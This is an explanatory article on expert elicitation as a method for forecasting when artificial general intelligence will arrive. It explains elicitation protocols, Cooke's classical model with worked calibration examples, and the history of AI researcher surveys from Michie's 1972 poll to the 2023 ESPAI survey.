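# Expert elicitation as a method for forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence

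## What is expert elicitation, and why use it to ask when AGI will arrive?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an unknown quantity as probabilities. Analysts use it when data and models alone cannot answer a question but someone still has to make a decision. Climate scientists have used it to estimate how likely the Atlantic's overturning circulation is to collapse, and food-safety researchers have used it to estimate how bacteria spread during chicken processing in the Netherlands. Since the 1970s, researchers have also asked AI specialists when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and none exists yet.

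Expert elicitation seeks "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", according to a standard definition from Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many such studies (*Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, 2014). O'Hagan (2019) writes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that simply asking experts what they think does not qualify, because naive questions bring out errors of judgement that psychologists know well and that the elicitation procedure is meant to limit. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, which can support policy until further research is available but does not replace that research.

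### What elicitation is not

Expert elicitation resembles an opinion poll but has a different aim. Pollsters want a sample that mirrors a population, and they report the share of people who hold each view. Morgan wants the range of responsible judgement in a field, so he picks experts to cover every major school of thought and asks each for the probability of an outcome. The two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse. "40% of researchers expect AGI by 2040" gives a share of people, while "Researchers give AGI a 40% chance by 2040" gives an average of their probabilities. That average would be the same if every researcher said 40% or if four in ten were certain AGI would arrive by 2040 and the rest were certain it would not.

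The best-known AGI studies mix the two approaches. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. It recruited them as a pollster would, but asked for probabilities and years, as an elicitation does. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, uses a standing panel instead. Neither has an interviewer challenge an expert's answers one by one, as Morgan's interviews do.

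A model-based forecast gets its date by calculation. The most influential one for AGI is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, explain, models of this family project when available computing power will match some anchor, typically an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. A sceptic can go through such a model and look for the faulty step. An elicited probability doesn't offer that. The expert may have run a model, remembered a trend or gone by feel, and the number looks the same in each case. (The boundary is leaky, since modellers pick many of their inputs by judgement too.)

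When the heads of AI companies announce that AGI is a few years off, they seldom say what would count as AGI or how sure they are. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reported that, as of early 2025, company leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years. It pointed out that such people tend to be optimistic about AI and have money to raise, but it also thought they had the best view of unreleased systems and had been among the most accurate about recent progress. An elicitation could include them, provided they answered the same defined question as everyone else and gave a probability. LEAP's organisers go further and ask about smaller events that anyone can check, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

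### What the probability means

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can draw on records of thousands of similar days. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if it happens at all, so there are no past cases to count. An expert's probability is therefore subjective, meaning that it expresses that person's degree of belief given all the evidence they have. The theory of subjective probability goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed it over the following decades.

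Subjective probabilities must still obey the laws of probability. An expert who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 cannot give it a 30% chance by 2050, because if it arrives by 2040 it has also arrived by 2050. Morgan adds that where there is plenty of evidence from identical repeated events, the belief should converge on the observed frequency. AGI's arrival is not a repeated event, so only the first constraint applies, and two well-informed people can give 10% and 90% for the same year without either breaking it.

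Even when experts know little, it is worth asking them for numbers, mainly because people interpret words like "likely" so differently. Morgan reports an exercise in which the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied between them by four orders of magnitude, and some members' "likely" overlapped with other members' "not likely". These were a few specialists on one committee, so thousands of readers would presumably disagree at least as much about what "AGI is likely by mid-century" means.

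### From a few numbers to a curve

A single probability cannot describe a belief about when AGI will arrive. The usual solution is a cumulative curve, which shows for each year the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Morgan illustrates this with a colleague's estimate of the drive to the airport. The colleague gives a 98% chance that the drive will take less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance that it will take more than 40. The second answer implies a 35% chance of arriving within 40 minutes, so the curve passes through 35% at 40 minutes and 98% at 60. The answers to a few more questions fill in the rest of the curve.

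Now take an expert on AGI who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070, with "by" meaning by the end of that year. Subtracting each figure from the next shows where the expert's belief lies:

| Period | Probability that AGI first arrives then |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 40% |
| 2041 to 2070 | 40% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% |

The 10% figure means that the expert thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely but would not be astonished by it. The 90% figure means that the expert sees a 10% chance that AGI will still not exist at the end of 2070. The 80% interval between those two years is lopsided, extending ten years before 2040 and thirty years after.

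The 50% point, 2040, is the expert's median year, which means AGI is as likely to come by then as to come later or not at all. The expert gives the whole decade up to 2040 a 40% chance, or about four percentage points a year on average, so they think AGI is unlikely to arrive in any single year. People often misread a median year as a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. The expert can also still expect AGI after the median year has passed. If 2040 ends with no AGI and the expert has learned nothing else, half of the original probability is ruled out. Of the remaining 50 points, 40 fall before the end of 2070, so the chance of AGI by then is now 40/50, or 80%. If those 40 points are spread evenly over the thirty years, the new median is around 2059, almost two decades later, though the expert has not changed their mind about anything else.

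Survey researchers also build their curves from pairs of a year and a probability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected three such pairs from each respondent in the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, which they reported in the 2025 journal paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied years. The other half were given fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied probabilities. The team then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The survey's headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. It also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent a chance that AGI never arrives.

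Some median forecasts are conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example from LEAP. The organisers first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The 2050 median therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if it does gives about a 40% chance by 2050 overall. The unconditional median is later, probably in the second half of the 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.

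### What counts as AGI

Forecasters need a more testable definition of AGI than "matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work". LEAP's organisers require a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, so workers who improve by using AI do not raise the standard.

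The AI Impacts surveys use two other terms in place of AGI. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. This test is more demanding than LEAP's because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires the machine to be cheaper. Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. In an earlier survey, from 2012–13, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI in a weaker sense, to mean a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

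Full automation of labour (FAOL) is defined by occupations instead of tasks. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL could arrive while surgeons were still human, as long as machines able to replace them were feasible. This is easy to misread, and even Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording excludes. By definition the two milestones are nearly the same event, yet respondents have consistently dated them more than sixty years apart.

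Other forecasts concern the consequences of AI, such as when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will spread through the economy.

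### Why ask experts?

Part of the appeal of expert elicitation is the intuition that questions about a subject should go to the people who study it. Someone who wants to know when the next eclipse will happen asks an astronomer. By the same reasoning, questions about when AGI will arrive should go to the people who study and build AI.

The more practical reason is that there are few alternatives. There are no earlier arrivals of AGI to study, and no model of its arrival is generally accepted. Among the models that Grace and colleagues list, the median arrival year ranges from 2052 for biological anchors, through 2064 for one based on emulating whole brains, to after 3000 for one that treats progress as a series of insights. A decision-maker who wanted to rely on a model would still need expert judgement to choose one.

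Meanwhile, governments and firms have to act. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who leads LEAP, told *The Economist* that good forecasts matter when the plausible outcomes include the automation of an appreciable portion of white-collar tasks (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger). This fits Morgan's general rule that elicitation is worth using when a decision must be made before the science that would inform it is available.

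Katja Grace, who has led all four ESPAI surveys, defends the practice in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. Her critics say that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future. Grace's main reply is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never states the guess. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models if they existed, but argues that without them, the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding.

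Her other reason is that the surveys show what researchers believe. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and the surveys showed that many did. This argument holds even if the forecasts are poor, because a survey can be good evidence of opinion in a field without predicting the future well.

The argument that we have to guess anyway is sound, but it does not show whose guess to use. Grace compares AI researchers with an official's unexamined hunch, but trained forecasters or simple trend lines might also beat that hunch. Morgan's first caution about the method is to ask whether anyone has predictive expertise on the topic. People can know a lot about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it, and he grows more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. AGI's arrival depends partly on investment and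 regulation as well as on technical problems. 80,000 Hours begins its review by saying that it would be great if there were experts who could say when to expect AGI, but there are only groups of experts with different weaknesses.

Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. When a forecast is worrying, she thinks the right response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis before anyone acts on the exact figure.

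## How is a formal elicitation run, and how are the experts' judgements tested?

A formal elicitation typically takes one to three person-months of work, according to Cooke and Goossens (2008). *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, their paper, reviews 45 expert panels on subjects from leaking pipe flanges to the Montserrat volcano. A company or public body with a decision to make had commissioned each panel. AGI surveys have adopted some of these panels' steps and left out others.

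### The steps of a study

The organisers start by choosing the experts, but there is no agreed method for doing this. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, calls the definition of an expert "still vague" and recommends a large, diverse group. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out that people with different perspectives can cross-examine each other's reasoning. In practice, most of the panels Cooke and Goossens reviewed had fewer than fifteen members.

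Next, the organisers write the questions and try them out on one expert. Each question must concern something observable in principle, which is why LEAP's definition of AGI is so detailed about costs and percentiles. Experts often object that a question leaves too much open. Cooke and Goossens advise interviewers to reply that the expert should include the missing factors in their uncertainty. An AI researcher who says that AGI's date depends on regulation would have to consider how regulation might turn out and how likely each outcome is.

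The experts then meet for training, or get a shorter version individually if they live far apart. They practise on about five questions whose answers the organisers know, and see how they score. They answer the real questions in a private session of up to half a day, though people tire after about two hours. For each quantity, the expert usually gives a 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentile. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th. Experts who protest that they don't know the answer are told that nobody does, and that they should set very wide bounds if they are very unsure.

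Much of this procedure is meant to counter known biases. Overconfident experts set their bounds too close together, so their 90% intervals miss the truth far more often than one time in ten. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Overconfidence may not explain every failure, because experts can also fail that test by leaning consistently high or low. Practice questions show experts how often their intervals miss.

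Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Many interviewers therefore ask for the ends of the range before the median, so that experts don't start from a best guess and adjust it too little.

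Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An AI researcher who answers the week after an impressive model release may think of recent successes and forget older disappointments. A common remedy is to have experts talk through the evidence on both sides before giving any number.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

At the end, the organisers usually want to combine the experts' probability distributions into one. They can ask the experts to agree on it or calculate it themselves. The main protocols differ largely in how they combine the distributions and how much the experts talk to each other.

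The RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest of these methods, in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and they answer again, usually for two or three rounds. RAND researchers used it in 1964 to forecast technology decades ahead. Anonymity lets panellists change their minds without embarrassment and keeps a famous panellist's reputation from swaying the others. The answers normally draw closer together from round to round. The panellists may have learned from each other, or they may only have moved towards the middle of the group's answers after seeing the summary. The final figures alone don't show which happened.

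Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which relies on discussion led by a facilitator. Each expert first writes down private judgements. The group then reviews them, debates the differences and agrees on a distribution that an impartial outsider could reasonably hold after listening to the discussion, though the experts need not hold it themselves. Discussion can catch misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, but the result depends heavily on whether the facilitator can keep the most forceful expert from dominating.

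IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a more recent descendant of Delphi. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored emerging issues privately, discussed them and then scored them again, and the organisers combined the second scores by formula. Participants used the discussion to share information and clarify wording, and did not have to agree. The protocol also works remotely. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which covers how African wildlife fares under different land uses, each group of experts began with a one-hour online meeting, and their comments often led the organisers to redraw the species groups. Most expert judgement still comes from informal and largely untested procedures. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) attributes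 this to a lack of worked examples.

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA can all improve how experts form their estimates, but organisers can find out whether those estimates are good only by adding questions with known answers.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built his method around such questions. He named it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert's percentiles as a hypothesis that can be tested against data.

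The data come from seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know and the experts do not. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers told 48 experts that 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had been tested for salmonella in 2016 and asked how many were positive. The answer was 200, while the average of the experts' median estimates was 533.

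An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the percentiles are right, the true value has a 5% chance of falling in the bottom bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions. Suppose two experts, A and B, each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th percentile |
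|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, out of ten | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The truth fell outside A's 90% intervals twice and outside B's eight times. The calibration score measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match what happened. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the full calculation, which starts with this statistic:

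2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the observed share of true values in a bin, p is the expected share, and Σ means adding up over the four bins. The sum is the relative entropy between the observed and expected shares. It is zero when they match exactly and grows as they move apart. For the two experts it works out as follows:

- A: 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.9
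- B: 20 × [2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45)] ≈ 27.3

The score is a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If the questions are independent and numerous, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (four bins, minus one because the shares must add up to one). That gives A a score of about 0.83 and B a score of about 0.000005. A's score is the highest possible on ten questions, because matching the expected shares exactly would require fractions of a true value in the bins.

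An expert can be well calibrated and still give intervals too wide to be useful, so Cooke adds an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. The score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to a flat one over that range, averaged over all the questions. If the extended range is 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, while one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

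An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose expert A always gave the wide intervals and expert B the narrow ones. Before any cutoff is applied, A's weight is about 0.19 and B's is about 0.000006, so A counts roughly 30,000 times as much, even though B's answers were five times as informative. In practice, the information score only matters between experts with similar calibration.

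The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. To set the cutoff below which experts get no weight, the analyst scores this combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cutoff that maximizes the product of its calibration and information scores. This can leave very few experts with any weight. In 15 of Cooke and Goossens's 45 panels, one expert received all of the weight. Cooke and Goossens tell uneasy clients that the other experts are still useful because they show how well the answer would hold up if someone dropped out.

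Cooke proved that with a cutoff and a large number of questions, experts get the highest expected weight only by stating percentiles they believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether they have the same incentive on each individual question, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Does performance weighting work?

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with an average that weighted every expert equally. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 44 of the 45 panels.

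That result is weaker than it looks because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. Clemen had already tested performance weights on fresh questions by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in five.

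Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, used half of each study's questions to set the weights and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of their doing better in 21 or more. The probability for 20 or more is about 0.005, and the two halves of a study aren't independent either. The result still favours performance weights.

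Cooke also argued that Clemen's procedure is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) illustrate this with a coin in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the tail that the forecast is supposed to predict. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always leans away from the removed result. The bias is real, but neither expert in this example has any skill for the weights to reflect, so it doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's 14 studies.

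Colson and Cooke ran their own test on 33 newer studies. In each, they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. In a study of surgical procedures, however, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them.

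Performance weights gained from producing narrower distributions, but they were somewhat less well calibrated. Their mean calibration score on the held-out questions in the 49 studies was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so both scores are respectable. Someone mainly worried about false precision could reasonably stay with equal weights, and Cooke and Goossens have no scientific objection as long as the combined forecast is acceptably calibrated.

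Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences in scores were only luck, shuffling should have barely changed how widely the scores were spread. Scores in the real panels were spread much more widely than in the shuffled ones, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, but they have published the data, and critics can use it, as Clemen did for his test.

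### How AGI surveys compare

The 2023 ESPAI survey omits several steps of a study like Cooke's:

| Step | Study using Cooke's model | 2023 ESPAI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts | Small panel, picked individually | Everyone who had published in six venues; 2,778 replied |
| Defining the quantity | Written question, with an interviewer to clarify it | Written definition only |
| Training | Practice questions, with scores | No training session |
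| Eliciting | Private interview, three percentiles | Questionnaire, three pairs of a year and a probability |
| Feedback | Experts see how they scored in practice | No feedback before the final answer |
| Aggregation | Weights based on seed questions | Equal weights |

Some of these omissions result from the survey's size. Interviewing 2,778 people for two hours each would take more than 5,500 hours. But the survey reaches far more of the field than a panel of a dozen could, and its organisers don't have to choose which few experts to include. Training and a second round would be easier to add than interviews, because both can happen online.

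ESPAI does not use seed questions to calculate its headline year, and LEAP's medians also count every panellist equally. However, AGI studies do ask questions that could serve as seed questions. ESPAI respondents also date narrower milestones, some of which have since been reached. Some deadlines have also passed in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which brought experts together with forecasters who had been accurate in the past. LEAP is the best placed of the three to use such questions because it has a standing panel. For example, once the answer to a question about self-driving taxis is known, its organisers can compare each panellist's accuracy on it with their AGI forecast.

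### What could a seed question for AGI be?

Cooke and Goossens count a seed question as relevant if the client would want an expert who did very badly on it to have less influence on the real question than one who did well. General-knowledge questions fail this test, because studies have found that people's scores on them don't predict their performance in their own field.

The best seed questions closely resemble the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before they forecast future ones. A Dutch study of flood defences had to extrapolate further. Its seed questions concerned the ratio of predicted to measured water levels about 2 metres above a baseline, but the client wanted the same ratio above 3.5 metres. Even specialists can choose poor seed questions. A study of space debris asked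 how many tracked particles had entered orbit each year between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random.

For AGI, seed questions can only be about things that have already happened or will happen soon, such as next year's benchmark scores or chip sales. An expert can do well on these by extending recent trends. The date of AGI also depends on whether those trends continue for long enough and whether some ability proves much harder than the rest. A good record over twelve months is little evidence of skill at judging that. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about prediction platforms, that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. The evidence for performance weighting doesn't settle whether skill on seed questions carries over to forecasting AGI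 either. Colson and Cooke tested their weights on other seed questions from the same studies, because the quantities that clients ask about rarely become known.

The outcomes of AI seed questions also tend to share a common cause, but the calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that when they aren't, well-calibrated experts can look badly calibrated. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

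Benchmark scores, chip sales and AI revenue probably depend on each other at least as much. If AI progresses faster than the field expected during the test year, most true values will be above most experts' medians. A careful expert could then lose nearly all their weight, while one who always predicts rapid progress would score very well. Adding more questions from the same year would not help much. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's suggestion that the model probably needs more than ten seed questions. For AI, these would ideally come from several years. Seed questions with ten-year deadlines would be better still, but the scores would arrive too late for many of the decisions the forecast was meant to inform.

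When an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens recommend a more modest goal, such as what they call a census, which describes the spread of views in an expert community without claiming to have tested them. ESPAI's equal weights make sense for a census. Near-term questions could still be useful as a filter, because if someone's 90% intervals for next year miss eight times out of ten, there is little reason to trust their narrow range for AGI.

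## What dates have AI researchers given when surveyed?

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie sorted the answers into a few wide classes, including 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the true median could be well before or after 2022. He also took one answer from each person without a probability, so the results don't show how confident respondents were.

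### Small polls, 2009 to 2013

Few researchers ran such surveys again until 2009, when Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who work specifically on general intelligence. They asked by what year each of several milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. For passing the Turing test, in which a machine must convince judges in a written conversation that it is a person, the median answers were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The dates moved by only a few years when respondents imagined a huge increase in funding.

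Twenty-one people at an AGI conference are a poor guide to the field, because people who think AGI is centuries away seldom attend. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reach a wider range of opinion. They wanted to know how many researchers worried about superintelligent machines within decades and how many dismissed the idea as science fiction. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups to take the survey, and 170 (31%) answered.

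The four groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. For HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees, 2048 among attendees of the philosophy and theory conference, and 2050 in each of the other groups. The AGI conference attendees gave 72 of the 170 answers, so the group with the earliest date also had the most weight in the overall median of 2040. This is why Müller and Bostrom summarise their result as an even chance "around 2040-2050". The overall median year for a 90% chance was 2075.

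The average of the individual 50% years was much later, at 2081, because a few respondents gave very distant dates.

### Surveys of published researchers, 2016 to 2023

For the first ESPAI in 2016, AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, rather than approaching conference attendees or well-known researchers as earlier surveys had. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and 50% by 2061.

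*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the survey's combined forecast, which gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within about 120 years. The median individual answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. According to AI Impacts, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 survey asked different groups about different machines, so the change from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that AI researchers had grown more cautious. Müller and Bostrom's machine only has to match a typical person in most professions, while HLMI in the 2016 survey has to beat human workers at every task and cost less. The 2016 respondents did ordinary machine-learning research, and few of them would have gone to an AGI conference.

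Forecasts can vary greatly with the definition of human-level AI, as a survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed. In the summer of 2018, they asked 165 people at three AI conferences about AI's ability to automate the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it could automate 99% within 50 years. People at the one conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two, much as the AGI conference attendees had in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

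Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in late 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. About 17% of the researchers they invited took part, and 296 gave dates for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. That is 17 years later than Gruetzemacher's result for a similar share of tasks, though the two surveys took place only about a year apart. Differences in the samples, the exact wording, and how each team combined the answers could each explain some of the gap.

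AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly the same questions, and 738 researchers answered, a 17% response rate. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2059. Grace and colleagues later cleaned the data more thoroughly and revised the 2059 figure to 2060, so sources cite both years. The forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2164.

The third ESPAI ran in October 2023 and was by far the largest, with 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of these, 1,714 contributed to the HLMI forecast and 774 to the FAOL forecast. Respondents now put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and the chance of FAOL at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Grace and colleagues also asked which existing occupation would be among the last to become automatable. Respondents most often named jobs in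 the "computer and mathematical" category, which would include most AI researchers.

The table lists the main surveys up to 2023. The last two columns give the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI and how many years away that was at the time of the survey. For Michie, the year is the median of respondents' single guesses.

| Year of survey | Survey | Respondents (response rate) | What machines must be able to do | 50% year | Years ahead |
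|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | Show adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | about 28 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher | 165 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 | 25 |
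| 2018 | Gruetzemacher | 165 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | 50 |
| 2019 | Zhang | 296 (17%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | 2,778 (about 15%) | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys, the 50% year hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060, so the wait shortened by about a year for each year that passed. This is what one would expect if the field had progressed about as fast as researchers predicted. The 10% year moved later over the same period, from 2025 to 2029. The 50% year did not become much earlier until the 2023 survey.

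None of these years represents a consensus. Grace and colleagues found that individual forecasts varied widely in both 2022 and 2023. The confidence interval around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023, but they caution that this came from the larger sample and not from closer agreement. Respondents seem to have been partly aware of the disagreement. When asked how much their own view of HLMI's timing differed from a typical colleague's, 44% chose "not much", 46% chose "a moderate amount", and only 10% chose "a lot".

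### Why did the date fall by 13 years between 2022 and 2023?

The two surveys were only fourteen months apart, a period that AI Impacts calls eventful and that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The most obvious explanation for the fall is that researchers changed their minds after seeing what these systems could do. It could also reflect a change in who answered, because AI Impacts drew a new sample in 2023 and recruited from more places.

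The 2022 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML. For 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). If authors at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner, the forecast date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked for this and report that the wider recruitment did not appear to have a notable effect on opinion.

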